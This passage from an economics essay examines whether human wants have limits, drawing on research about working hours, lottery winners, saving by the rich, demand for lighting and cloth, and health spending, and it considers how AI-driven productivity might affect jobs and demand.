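Boppart and Krusell call Keynes "wildly off quantitatively" but right about the direction. His guess looks more reasonable given the first row, which shows that the working week had just shrunk from 57 hours to 48 in sixteen years. Another century at the same percentage rate would have brought it to 16, close to his guess, though he doesn't say that he extrapolated from this. But the fall had unusual causes, and hours per worker never again fell as fast for long. Huberman and Minns note that historians credit wider voting rights, stronger unions and the campaign for an eight-hour day, which the new International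 Labour Organization took up in 1919.

Keynes imagined a fifteen-hour week of three-hour shifts for people with jobs. Without vacations, that comes to 780 hours a year, and the average German worker still works 1,343. The average across all adults in rich countries is much closer to Keynes's figure, at 18.9 hours a week, but it includes students and pensioners.

### Individual choice or public policy

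*How Much Does the World Work?* (Gethin and Saez, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the idea that people work less because they are richer. Gethin and Saez assembled labor surveys from 160 countries and found that income explains only a small part of the variation in hours. Hours per adult were highest in middle-income countries and lower in both poor and rich ones. Americans aged 20 to 59, including those without jobs, averaged about 30 hours of paid work a week in 1900 and average about the same today. Men work less than they did and women do more paid work, and in many regions these changes offset each other.

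Work declined most clearly among the young and the old. Teenagers in richer countries work less because they are in school, and older people because they have pensions. Once Gethin and Saez account for schooling and pensions, national income no longer predicts how much either group works.

This doesn't rule out the income effect, because schools and pensions cost money. A country that grows rich enough to let its 68-year-olds stop working has used some of its wealth to give them free time, even if it did so by law rather than through individual decisions. Controlling for pensions may therefore remove part of the income effect. The stability of hours at prime working age is stronger evidence against the effect, although it combines a fall among men with women's move from unpaid to paid work.

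Gethin and Saez also disagree with Bick and colleagues' finding that people in the poorest countries work the longest hours. Different data may partly explain this. Gethin and Saez cover almost everyone in the world, while Bick and colleagues base their main results on 48 countries with closely comparable surveys that run through the whole year. Year-round coverage matters where many people farm, since a survey taken only at harvest time would overstate their hours.

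Politics also affected how fast hours fell. Andreescu and colleagues date most of the decline to between 1860 and 1980, when unions and workers' parties were growing, and call the link between productivity and hours "political" rather than purely economic. In Belgium, giving all men the vote in 1893 led to a series of laws that shortened the working week. But hours also fell in the United States and Canada, where such laws had little effect and workers bargained with employers who were competing for them. It seems likely that rising incomes let people work less, and that laws and unions largely determined how much of the gain they took as time off. If so, AI could make a society much richer without shortening its working week.

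### Why Americans work longer than Europeans

Americans worked slightly less than Europeans in 1960 and about 20 percent more in 2000, so economists have looked for a cause that changed in between. Edward Prescott argued in 2004 that the cause was taxes. If a government takes half of each extra dollar earned, a worker who takes an hour off loses only half an hour's pay. If the government returns the money as health care and pensions, people are not much poorer, so they have little reason to make up the lost income by working more. Alberto Alesina and two colleagues instead attributed the change to European unions and labor regulations.

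The evidence favors Alesina's side, though not decisively. Gethin and Saez's technical paper, *Global Working Hours*, finds that people of prime working age work less where labor taxes are higher. But the link disappears once they control for limits on working hours and for the share of workers in formal jobs. Countries with high taxes also tend to regulate hours heavily, so the two effects are hard to separate. Time off accounted for 45 percent of the difference in yearly hours between Germans and Americans in 2000, when Germans had 42.5 days of vacation and public holidays and Americans had 20.

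Huberman and Minns think both sides start too late in history. They find that by about 1900, when taxes were low and unions weak, workers in the United States, Canada and Australia already worked longer hours than Europeans at the same level of income. They suggest that geography was one reason, because people in less crowded countries could live near their jobs, and a short commute makes it easier to work an extra day. This explanation is speculative, since it rests on comparing 14 countries that differ in many other ways. Henning (2019), in *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, uses New Zealand's history to dispute their method and their doubts about policy.

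The income effect can't explain the gap in working hours between Americans and Europeans, because Americans are at least as rich. It better explains the larger gap between rich and poor countries. In *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos modeled both taxes and income effects, and found that income effects account for most of that larger gap.

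### Long hours among the best paid

If higher pay leads people to work less, the best paid should have the shortest hours. Bick and colleagues find this pattern within most countries, but in the richest ones the better paid work as long as everyone else or longer. In the United States, low-paid workers once had the longest days, but the pattern has since reversed. Across the European Union in 2025, managers worked 40.6 hours a week and people in elementary occupations, such as cleaning, worked 31.8, according to The Brussels Times' *EU working hours decline in a decade of shorter weeks across sectors* (2026).

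One explanation is that long hours lead to promotion. Linda Bell and Richard Freeman argued that Americans work longer than Germans because American pay is more unequal, so moving up brings a bigger reward. An associate at a law firm who stays until nine is working more for a partnership worth several times her salary than for that evening's pay. If AI widened the gap between the best-paid jobs and the rest, the people competing for those jobs might work longer even as the country grew richer. Other possible explanations are that well-paid work is more interesting, or that people who like working rise to better jobs.

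Other workers may want shorter hours but be unable to get them. The OECD's *Employment Outlook* (2026) reports that workers' preferences have shifted toward fewer hours since the pandemic. But an employer that spends $10,000 a year on each worker's health insurance would spend $20,000 if it split one 40-hour job between two people. Fortune's reporter found that executives whose staff use AI to do eight hours' work in as little as two aren't sending them home early.

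But employers sometimes offer shorter hours and find that workers have little interest. In the early 1990s, Volkswagen and Bell Canada both offered shorter hours during a downturn so that more people could keep their jobs. Observers judged Volkswagen's program a success, but Bell Canada dropped its plan in less than a year because workers showed little enthusiasm. German unemployment insurance had long made up part of the pay that workers lost when their hours were cut, while the Canadian system had excluded people on reduced hours for decades. The hours workers say they want may therefore depend on what they are used to.

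### New things to buy and better ways to relax

New goods may have kept people working by giving them more reasons to earn. This fits the fact that hardly any Americans work only 17 weeks a year, which Autor calculates would be enough to match a 1915 income. New goods can't explain why Americans work so much more than Germans, who can buy the same phones and cars, but they could explain why neither country is close to a fifteen-hour week.

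Some new products have the opposite effect, because they make free time more enjoyable. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (2017), Mark Aguiar, Mark Bils, Kerwin Charles and Erik Hurst tried to explain why American men aged 21 to 30 had cut their working hours more than older men since the early 2000s. Young men were spending much more time on video games, but that could have been because they had less work. The economists therefore estimated how much more people play when they have more free time, and attributed the rest of the increase to better games. They concluded that better games and other computer entertainment had reduced young men's working hours by 1.5 to 3 percent, which is between 38 and 79 percent of the extra decline compared with older men.

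Alexandr Kopytov, Nikolai Roussanov and Mathieu Taschereau-Dumouchel made a broader version of the argument in *Cheap Thrills* (2020). Recreation has become much cheaper over the past century, and they estimate that this explains a large fraction of the decline in working hours across OECD countries. People once had to buy a theater ticket to see a play but can now watch films all weekend for a few dollars, which makes time off cheaper and more enjoyable.

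If people work less because leisure has improved, falling hours are weaker evidence that they are running out of things to buy. A man who works less because his games are better may value extra money as much as his grandfather did, but value his evenings more. The implied limit on the benefits of consumption would then be higher, or might not exist. AI could reduce working hours further by making entertainment better and almost free, while expensive new products, such as treatments that slow aging, would give people a reason to keep earning.

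### Shorter hours as an answer to AI

The economist Dean Baker thinks governments and employers could keep AI from causing mass unemployment by shortening work hours. In *The GOP Wants to Put Workers Under AI's Thumb*, published by Common Dreams, he writes that productivity has been rising for more than 200 years and "we have long known how to deal with it; we shorten work hours." He also argues in *Big insight for the AI will take all the jobs gang* (2026) that working hours are not fixed. Elsewhere, he points out that Western Europeans have taken much of their productivity growth as time off, and their work year is now about 20 percent shorter than Americans'.

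Shorter hours could offset moderate productivity gains without reducing employment. If AI raised output per hour by 25 percent and everyone went from a 40-hour week to 32 hours, the same number of workers would produce as much as before. Their weekly pay would stay the same if hourly pay also rose by 25 percent, but it would fall if employers kept the gains.

Yearly hours per worker in the United States fell from 2,316 in 1929 to 1,756 in 1938, below the level in 2000, partly because the government encouraged firms to share out scarce work. Many of those workers had too little work and too little money, so hours can fall quickly even when people still want more than they can buy.

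Much faster progress would leave less time to adjust. If Americans worked as few hours as Germans, that would offset a 34 percent rise in productivity. Productivity would rise that much in about ten years at 3 percent growth a year, but in just over one year at 30 percent. People also haven't chosen to cut their hours nearly this much in response to past productivity growth. If productivity doubled and they responded as they have since 1800, a 40-hour week would shrink to 36 hours, and customers would have to buy 80 percent more for everyone to keep their jobs.

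## How much money people say they want, and what they do with plenty

Trends in working hours combine the income and substitution effects of higher pay. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people how much money they want, or by studying people who receive money without working for it.

### The price of an ideal life

In 2022 the psychologists Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno published a survey of about 8,000 people in 33 countries. They asked people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and choose a lottery prize that would pay for it. The prizes ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the one before, and all had the same odds. They used a lottery because people might otherwise have thought about the long hours or crimes it could take to get rich (Bain 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*).

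Fewer than a quarter of participants chose $100 billion, which would have made them the richest person in the world. Bain and Bongiorno reasoned that people with unlimited wants would always choose that amount. In 86 percent of the countries studied, most people chose $10 million or less, according to Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* (2022). In India and Russia, most chose $1 million or less.

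Quartz reported in *How much money would you need to live your ideal life* that 39 percent of respondents in Indonesia chose the top prize of $100 billion, compared with 32 percent in the United States and 8 percent in both China and Russia. CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, reported that most Americans wanted at least €95 million. Younger people were more likely to choose the top prize, but gender, education and social class made little difference. The top prize was also more popular in countries where people accept inequality and put the group before the individual, though China was an exception.

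These sums are large for most people, though modest for a billionaire. Ignoring interest, a 38-year-old who expects to live to 78 could spend $250,000 a year from a $10 million prize. That is about eighteen times world output per person, which is about $14,000 a year and would take almost a century to reach $250,000 at 3 percent annual growth, or about eleven years at 30 percent. A $1 million prize would provide just $25,000 a year, so some people who chose it may have planned to keep working, or may not have worked out how long the money would last.

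The survey's main weakness is that the answers were hypothetical. Someone who thinks $10 million is enough might win it, get used to a bigger house, and then want a boat. People also had to picture an ideal life from things they already knew about. If a company later sold a treatment that added twenty healthy years, many of them might want more money.

It is also odd that so many people turned down the top prize, since they could have kept $10 million and given the rest away. Perhaps they didn't think of this, or didn't want the trouble of being so rich. People who chose $100 billion were more likely to say they would use the money to help others, so the survey may partly measure whether people considered others' needs as well as their own.

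Some people may have avoided the most extreme answer because it was extreme. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* describes a survey of 13,000 people in 49 countries, in which only about 15 percent said their ideal level of happiness was the maximum possible. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) If most people don't ask for maximum happiness, it is less surprising that they don't ask for unlimited money. But they may sincerely want a moderate amount of both.

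### A list of ten goods

Economists responded to the survey by citing older research by Richard Easterlin. He had used American surveys from 1975 to 1991 in which people looked at a list of ten goods, such as a second car, a vacation home and travel, and said which they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that wants rise as fast as income, so that people always want about two more of the goods than they have.

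Bain and Bongiorno (2024) reanalyzed the same surveys in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* They used all 11,865 respondents, whereas Easterlin had used selected groups. About a third had no unfulfilled wants on the surveys' list of ten goods, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average. This undermines Easterlin's conclusion, but it doesn't show that anyone had enough of everything, because a person who owns all ten goods may want an eleventh. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain replies that reviewers who made this objection had accepted the same list when Easterlin used it. He adds that only about half of the respondents wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average. That proportion rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so it isn't fixed by human nature.

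Bain also quotes a journal editor who rejected the reanalysis on the grounds that very few economists believe in "literal non-satiation." Bain takes this as a sign that textbook authors teach students something they know to be false. That seems too harsh, because an economist can doubt that anyone needs $100 billion and still assume that people on ordinary incomes would like more. But Bain is right to ask for evidence when a textbook states as fact that everyone's wants are unlimited.

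### What people do with a windfall

Lottery winners make real choices about work and spending. If they wanted only more goods, they would keep working and spend the prize on top of their pay. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues followed about 200,000 Swedish players of working age in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017). As in the Swedish study of winners' happiness, they compared players who had the same odds of winning.

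A prize of 1 million kronor, about $140,000, reduced a winner's yearly earnings by about 11,000 kronor, or 5.5 percent of the average. Winners worked 1.3 hours less a week and were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job. The drop in earnings began almost at once and lasted more than ten years. Cesarini and colleagues found no sign that winners changed employers or occupations, so most seem to have kept the same job and worked a little less. Their spouses also cut back, but by much less.

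In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) used tax records to compare 90,731 people who won at least $30,000 in a lottery with people who won in later years. Winners' wages fell by about 10 percent in the first year and slightly further after that. These effects were larger than those in the European studies, even when earnings and prizes were measured in the same way.

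The third study is the OpenResearch trial, the same experiment in which paying low-income Americans $1,000 a month produced no lasting gain in mental health. The payments raised recipients' household income by about 40 percent. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that recipients earned less, worked less and were less likely to have a job. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did. The table shows both lottery studies on the same scale.

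| Windfall | Change in yearly earnings | Change in weekly hours | Change in share with a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish lotteries, per $100,000 won | −$1,070 | −0.9 | −1.4 points |
| American lotteries, per $100,000 won | −$2,290 | not measured | −3.7 points |
| $1,000 a month for three years | −$1,800 | −1.4 | −3.9 points |

(The earnings figure for the OpenResearch trial covers all of a recipient's own income apart from the payments.)

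People in the trial used the extra time mostly for leisure. They didn't spend more time on child care or find better jobs, and few went back to school. Those who were out of work stayed out for an average of 8.6 months, up from 7.8.

Other cash programs have had different results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, covers 30 randomized American trials that reported effects on employment. On average, the share of people with jobs rose by 0.8 percentage points. The Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income, concludes in *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) that cash strengthens employment, but the report combines randomized trials with weaker studies and participants' own accounts. Only four of the 30 randomized trials gave money to 500 people or more. The OpenResearch trial deserves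 more weight than a typical pilot because it was one of the largest, and because Vivalt and colleagues could check survey answers against state payroll records, which showed a bigger fall in employment than the surveys did.

### How much free time is worth

The American lottery study also shows how winners divided their money between goods and free time. Golosov and colleagues calculated how much a household would have each year if it spread the prize over the rest of the winner's life. For each extra dollar a year, the household earned 52 cents less and paid 11 cents less tax on its earnings, so its take-home pay fell by about 42 cents. That left 58 cents for extra spending. Households that had earned more before the win put a larger share into free time.

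| Income before the win | Take-home pay given up per extra dollar | Extra spending per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 27 cents | 73 cents |
| Second quarter | 45 cents | 55 cents |
| Third quarter | 46 cents | 54 cents |
| Highest quarter | 50 cents | 50 cents |

Even the highest-earning quarter used half the money to buy more, so these households were not close to having enough goods. But many people value extra free time more than what they could have bought by working as much as before, so measuring only their spending would miss much of what they gained.

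The pattern doesn't prove that richer people want more time off than poorer people do, because an hour off costs richer people more in lost pay. Someone who takes home $60 an hour gives up 50 cents by working 30 seconds less, while someone who takes home $15 an hour gives up 27 cents by working 65 seconds less. The lowest earners were also more than twice as likely as the highest earners to stop work altogether after winning the same amount.

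For every dollar people in the OpenResearch trial received, their household's other income fell by about 29 cents, close to the 31 cents before tax for the poorest quarter of winners in the lottery study. But lottery winners saved most of their prize for later years, while people in the trial spent nearly all of each payment as it came or used it to work less.

Most of these windfalls were too small to show how people would behave with plenty. The typical American prize was worth about $1,900 a year after tax. Winners of more than $1 million cut their earnings by less than $1 a year for every $100 they won, compared with over $5.50 for winners of less than $300,000. A person who has already quit can't cut their earnings any further, however much they won, so the smaller figure doesn't mean that the big winners valued free time less.

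A lottery winner's friends still have to work, so a winner who takes Fridays off may spend them alone. If AI made everyone richer, friends could take the same day off. Free time might then be worth more to each of them, and people might cut their hours further than lottery winners do. But people could also keep earning to compete with neighbors who have more to spend.

### Saving by the rich

The marginal propensity to consume is the share of an extra dollar of income that a household spends. In a long-running survey of American families, the least wealthy fifth spent about 15 cents of an extra dollar between 1999 and 2013, and the wealthiest fifth spent about 6 cents. The difference could mean that the rich have most of what they want, or that the poor have bills they can't put off.

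Comparing people's incomes in a single year can exaggerate how much the rich save. A builder who earns twice as much as usual one year will probably save some of the extra for a bad year, even if builders eventually spend everything they earn. In *Do the Rich Save More?*, Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2000) therefore used estimates of lifetime income. They still found that people with higher lifetime incomes save a much larger share of their income. The share of an extra dollar that they save also rises with lifetime income, but less steeply.

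The economist Ludwig Straub (2019) estimated that when lifetime income is 10 percent higher, consumption is only about 7 percent higher. If that held at every income level, someone with ten times another person's income would spend about five times as much, and someone with a hundred times as much income would spend about 25 times as much. The share of income spent would keep falling while the amount spent kept rising, so a falling share doesn't by itself show that people reach a point where they want nothing more.

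Mian, Straub and Sufi (2020) found that saving by the richest 1 percent of Americans had grown sharply relative to national income since the early 1980s. Much of this saving financed borrowing by the government and other households. Money that a rich family doesn't spend can therefore let another household buy more, for example by funding its mortgage.

Much of what the rich save may be gains on assets they haven't sold. Andreas Fagereng and colleagues (2019) found in Norwegian tax records that wealthy people save about the same share of their income as everyone else if capital gains are left out. Suppose a woman earns $400,000, spends $300,000 and owns $10 million of shares that rise by 10 percent. She saves 25 percent of her income, or 79 percent if the $1 million gain is counted as both income and saving.

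She may not have decided that she has enough. If her shares rose because interest rates fell, they may pay the same dividends as before, and selling some would reduce her future income. But *Do the Rich Really Save More*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, suggests that studies may overstate the case when they attribute the high saving of the rich entirely to unsold capital gains.

### Why the rich might save

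People who save a lot may still have plenty of uses for the money. Dynan and colleagues found more evidence that the rich save to leave money to heirs and to prepare for uncertain income and medical bills than that they are simply more patient. Someone who keeps $2 million in case they need years of nursing care would badly want that care if they fell ill. Children may also later spend the money they inherit.

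Christopher Carroll argues in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (2000) that the very richest people accumulate more wealth than they would if they were saving only for their own or their heirs' future consumption. He thinks they either value wealth for its own sake or enjoy the power and status it brings.

A simple version of this idea shows why someone might save almost everything without ever having enough. Suppose a person splits a fortune, consuming *c* million dollars over the rest of their life and keeping *w* million. An extra million is worth 1/*c*² to them if they consume it and 1/(*w* + 4) if they keep it. Once they have more than $2 million, they do best when these two values are equal, so *w* = *c*² − 4.

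| Fortune | Consumed | Kept as wealth | Share consumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $2 million | $0 | 100% |
| $16 million | $4 million | $12 million | 25% |
| $106 million | $10 million | $96 million | 9% |
| $10.1 billion | $100 million | $10 billion | 1% |

Consumption rises in every row, so the person never stops wanting more goods. But in this example the total benefit from consumption has a ceiling (bounded utility), while the benefit from wealth has none. Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that this person had all they wanted, even though the person would welcome any amount of extra money.

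High saving among the rich is therefore reasonable evidence that they gain less and less from their own consumption compared with other uses of money, but poor evidence that they have run out of wants. When Warren Buffett pledged in 2010 to give away more than 99 percent of his fortune, he wrote that spending more than 1 percent of it on himself and his family would make them no happier. He still wanted to improve other people's health and welfare, and a charity that buys vaccines with his money adds to demand just as he would have by buying a yacht.

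## Whether spending on particular goods levels off

The rich save a larger share of their income than other people and divide their spending differently, so we can use household budgets to look for limits on demand one good at a time. The answer depends on whether we measure how much of a good people use, how much money they spend on it, or what share of their budget it takes. The average Briton used thousands of times more artificial light in 2000 than in 1800 and spent perhaps twice as much on it, but it took a much smaller share of income.

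### Food and the Engel curve

An Engel curve shows how spending on a good changes with income when prices stay the same. It is named after the German statistician Ernst Engel, who found in 1857 that poorer families spent a larger share of their budgets on food. If preferences were homothetic, so that rich and poor divided their budgets in the same proportions, every Engel curve would be a straight line starting from zero. A family whose income doubled would spend twice as much on potatoes, shoes and piano lessons, so each of these goods would have an income elasticity of 1.

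Food is the clearest exception. Suppose its income elasticity is 0.5, and a family earning $40,000 spends $8,000 on food, or 20 percent of its income. A family earning $160,000 would then spend $16,000, which is twice as much but only 10 percent of its income. Spending on food would level off only if the income elasticity fell to zero.

Richer American households don't just buy more of everything in the same proportions (their preferences aren't homothetic). In 2022, the highest-income fifth spent about 4.3 times as much as the lowest-income fifth, but Imas notes that the gap was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education, so it must have been smaller for some other things. Differences in age and family size may explain part of this pattern.

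### How much more light people use

Artificial light is a harder test than food, because its price has fallen much further and the body doesn't limit how much of it a person can use. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, the economist William Nordhaus experimented with wood fires, oil lamps and light meters to find out what people had paid for light itself, rather than for candles or kerosene. He calculated how long people had to work to buy 1,000 lumen-hours, which is about as much light as a candle gives off in 77 hours.

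According to Human Progress's *Lighting costs near nothing now*, Nordhaus found that prehistoric people needed 58 hours of work, mostly gathering wood. The figure fell to 5.4 hours by 1800, 13 minutes by 1900, and less than half a second by 1992, about 1/45,000 of the 1800 figure. Ordinary price indexes missed most of this decline. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), Nordhaus estimated that they had overstated the growth in light's price since the early nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

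The economist Luis Garicano has used light to argue that human demand has limits. If a good gets much cheaper, he reasons, people must buy proportionally more of it for it to stay as important in the economy. "But we don't use 40,000x more light than in 1800," he wrote in a post that New Savanna's *AI and economic growth* (2025) reproduces. "Maybe 100x."

The hundredfold figure is wrong, at least for the United Kingdom. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated British light use from records of the fuel burned for lighting and the efficiency of the lamps. Their *Seven centuries of energy services* (2006) found that use per person was 6,500 times higher in 2000 than in 1800, and total use 25,000 times higher. Their later paper, *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (2012), raised the estimate for total use to 40,000 times. An older Our World in Data page, which also draws on their work, implies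 that use per person rose 11,800-fold.

The estimates differ partly because early records are sparse, but even the lowest is 65 times Garicano's figure. Our World in Data puts use in 1800 at 1,100 lumen-hours per person, equal to one candle burning about 14 minutes a night. A hundred times that would run a 60-watt bulb for about 26 minutes a day. The actual figure for 2000 would keep two such bulbs burning day and night for every person in the country, though it includes light in places such as offices and shops.

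Garicano is right that light has become a smaller part of the economy. The 40,000-fold fall in price he gives is close to Nordhaus's figure, which reflects higher wages as well as cheaper light. Fouquet and Pearson found that the price in constant pounds fell about 3,000-fold while income per person rose 15-fold, making light about 45,000 times more affordable. Use per person rose 6,500-fold, about a seventh as much, so the share of income spent on light fell by about six-sevenths. Budget figures in econlife's *The light side of economic growth* (2018) show a similar decline, from about 4 percent of a middle-class urban household's income in 1800 to less than 1 percent in the 1990s. But people can spend a smaller share of their income on something while using far more of it, so the decline doesn't show that they had all the light they wanted.

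Changes in total spending are more informative. *Long Run Trends in Energy Services, 1300-2000* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2005) lists prices and quantities, and multiplying them gives a rough estimate of what the country spent on light. All amounts are in 2000 prices.

| Year | Price per million lumen-hours | Total use (trillion lumen-hours) | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £6,630 | 0.05 | £0.3 billion |
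| 1850 | £1,175 | 0.35 | £0.4 billion |
| 1900 | £276 | 11 | £3.0 billion |
| 1950 | £10 | 250 | £2.5 billion |
| 2000 | £1.70 | 1,270 | £2.2 billion |

British spending on light rose about ninefold in the nineteenth century, then fell by more than a quarter in the twentieth, even though the population grew and became much richer. Fouquet and Pearson warn that their data are reliable only for broad trends, but the reversal fits their estimates of how people responded to prices. The price elasticity of light was about 1.2 until the middle of the nineteenth century and rose to 1.7 by the 1890s, but was between 0.5 and 0.7 throughout the twentieth century.

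Part of the nineteenth-century boom came from new customers. Many households couldn't afford to install gas pipes, but from the 1860s poorer families could buy kerosene lamps, and from the 1890s they could pay for gas by putting coins in a meter. Once nearly every home had good lighting, further price cuts could increase consumption only among existing customers.

Other researchers see no such slowdown. Jeff Tsao and Paul Waide, whose data cover six continents and three centuries, estimate that the price and income elasticities of light are both close to 1, which would keep spending on light a constant share of income. But Fouquet and Pearson calculate that with both elasticities at 1, light use per person in Britain would have risen 24-fold between 1950 and 2000, whereas it rose about fivefold. They suggest that demand for light may be starting to saturate. By the early twenty-first century,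 a 10 percent rise in income increased light use by only 2.5 to 4 percent. The lighting record therefore contains some evidence that people are getting close to having enough light, but only from the last few decades, after an enormous increase in use.

### When higher productivity adds jobs

Price elasticity also determines whether an industry gains or loses workers when it becomes more productive. Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 shirts a week, and a new machine lets each make 11 shirts instead of 10. The price falls by about 9 percent if labor is the only cost, wages stay the same, and the savings go to customers. The number of jobs then depends on how many more shirts people buy.

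| Price elasticity | Shirts sold | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,210 | 110 |
| 1 | 1,100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1,049 | 95 |

Employment, like total spending on shirts, grows only if the price elasticity is greater than 1. Rising incomes or a larger population could also increase sales, and imports could reduce local jobs. The rule covers one industry, so we can't use it to predict whether the five workers who lose their jobs in the last case find work elsewhere.

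In *Automation and Jobs* (2019), the economist James Bessen studied two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars and found that automation at first added jobs because demand was highly elastic. Later, demand became "satiated" and further automation cut jobs. American mills making broadwoven textiles employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, while employment in primary steel fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen acknowledges that trade caused some of these losses, especially after the mid-1990s, but attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

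Elasticity probably fell in cloth for much the same reason as in lighting. When cloth is expensive, each member of a family may own only one set of clothes, and a price cut lets the family buy second sets, then curtains and better bedding. Once the family has full wardrobes, the same percentage cut leads to few extra purchases. In a 2017 draft, Bessen reports that a simple model of demand accurately explains both the rise and the fall in employment.

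Bessen uses "satiated" to mean that people no longer buy enough extra cloth to make up for the labor saved. This is a weaker condition than economists' usual definition of satiation, because at an elasticity of 0.5, customers still buy more whenever the price falls. His history therefore shows that an industry can start losing jobs long before people have all they want of its product. It also suggests that similar automation could have opposite effects on jobs in two industries today. Cheaper legal advice might attract many people who now go without a lawyer, while cheaper payroll software might only save work for firms that already process every paycheck.

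In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle (2026) expects AI to become a small part of the economy. She points out that electricity generation accounts for only about 2 percent of British GDP and printing for 0.5 percent, though the modern economy depends on both. She argues that if AI makes many kinds of mental work cheap, their share of the economy will fall too. This seems likely in the long run if demand for mental work follows the same path as demand for light. But British spending on light grew for most of a century before it fell, so AI's share could also rise for a long time before it falls.

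### From farms and factories to services

When people spend a smaller share of their income on food and cloth, something else has to take a larger share. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021) studied how spending and jobs move between agriculture, manufacturing and services, using household surveys from the United States and India and records from 39 countries since the Second World War. The income elasticity of demand was lowest for agriculture and highest for services.

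They wanted to know how much of the movement came from changes in relative prices and how much from rising incomes. If washing machines get cheaper and haircuts don't, a family may spend a larger share of its money on haircuts simply because its next washing machine costs less, which is a price effect. If prices stay the same and the family gets a raise, it may hire a cleaner or go out to dinner more often, which is an income effect.

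In the 2020 draft's model, income effects account for over 73 percent of the predicted movement of jobs within countries. A 2019 version put the figure at over 75 percent, and Imas cites that earlier figure in arguing that AI will shift spending toward human services. The model doesn't capture everything that happened, so both percentages apply only to the movement it predicts.

The result also depends on how economists model preferences. Timo Boppart used American data with only two categories, goods and services, and found that income and price effects mattered about equally. His formula links how people respond to income with how they respond to prices, while Comin and colleagues let the two vary independently. Their model fits the data from their 39 countries better than Boppart's, so income effects probably matter more than price effects, but the exact split is uncertain.

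Whether the shift toward services slows as people grow richer matters more for the question of satiation. Many older models assume it does. In these models, each household must first buy a fixed minimum of food, and once it can easily afford this, it divides any extra money in nearly constant proportions. Comin and colleagues tested this with data from rich countries between 1970 and 2005. They split the data at the median income and found no clear difference between the richer and poorer halves in how strongly spending shifted as income rose. The pattern was also similar for American households at different income levels.

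If the shift never slows, manufactured goods could shrink to a tiny share of spending without anyone having enough of them. Suppose a country spends equal amounts on manufactured goods and services, and each time its total real spending doubles, the ratio of spending on services to spending on manufactured goods rises by 20 percent. After ten doublings, total spending would be about a thousand times higher, and manufactured goods would make up only 14 percent of it. Yet people would be spending about 285 times as much on them as before.

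Comin and colleagues' model assumes that people always benefit from having more. It can be used to describe how a growing budget shifts from one kind of good to another, but not to test whether people would eventually stop wanting a bigger budget. The results therefore don't show that people will always want more services.

### Health as a growing want

Health care is the strongest candidate for a want that grows as other wants approach their limits. Robert Hall and Charles Jones argue that extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. In their model, people divide their money between health and other consumption, and choose to spend a larger share of their income on health as they get richer. Hall and Jones projected that the best share for Americans would probably exceed 30 percent by the middle of this century.

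The bounded formula used earlier, 1 − e^(−*c*), shows how strong this effect can be. As with the value of a statistical life, an extra year is worth that year's utility divided by the marginal utility of money, or e^*c* − 1 units of consumption. That is about $128,000 for someone who consumes $40,000 a year, or two units, and about $1.07 million for someone who consumes $80,000. Doubling consumption makes the extra year worth more than eight times as much because the person has so little left to gain from buying other things. A ceiling on the benefit of consumption within each year can therefore lead people to want more medicine.

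Whether people spend more on health depends on what medicine can do for them. A person who would gladly pay $1 million for another year of life would have nothing to buy if no treatment could provide it. If AI made effective treatments very cheap, people could live much longer while spending a smaller share of their income on health, just as they now use more light than in the past for a smaller share of their income. In his reply to Garicano on New Savanna, the economist Arnold Kling writes that demand has grown faster than productivity in health care and education, but that AI could eventually reverse this. He would bet that the change is at least two or three decades away.

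Rising health spending also doesn't always mean that each person wants more care. In Silicon Continent's *Can AI solve Europe's problems?*, Garicano cites a projection that age-related public spending in Europe will rise from 25 percent of GDP to 29 percent by 2070. One cause is that Europe will have more old people. Another is that hospitals must raise nurses' pay to compete with employers whose productivity is growing faster, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. A country could spend a larger share of its income on nursing even if each patient received the same care as before.

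### Whether total spending levels off

Total spending can keep growing even if spending on every existing good eventually stops growing, as long as new goods arrive. Aoki and Yoshikawa's *Demand saturation – creation and economic growth* models an economy in which demand for each good grows quickly at first and then levels off. In the model, economic growth slows as demand for existing goods saturates, and new goods sustain it.

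The number of new goods added each year has to keep rising for growth to stay at the same rate. Suppose an economy has 100 goods, each with steady sales of $10 billion a year, and adds ten similar goods every year. Total sales grow 10 percent in the first year, but by the time there are 1,000 goods, ten more add only 1 percent. If the number of goods instead grows 10 percent a year, so do total sales. Faster machines alone wouldn't sustain growth in this example, since people already buy all they want of the older goods.

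Household surveys can show whether a limit on spending is permanent. Suppose that in 1970, British families above a certain income all spent about £2 a week on telephone calls, so the Engel curve was flat at the top. If similar families later spent £30 a week on mobile phones and broadband, the curve might still be flat at the top, but at a much higher level. *Escaping Satiation Dynamics* (Chai and Moneta, 2014) used British household data to study how spending rises past such limits. It is hard to tell from these surveys why a limit rose, since people might spend more because a product got better, because advertisers persuaded them, or because their neighbors had bought it.

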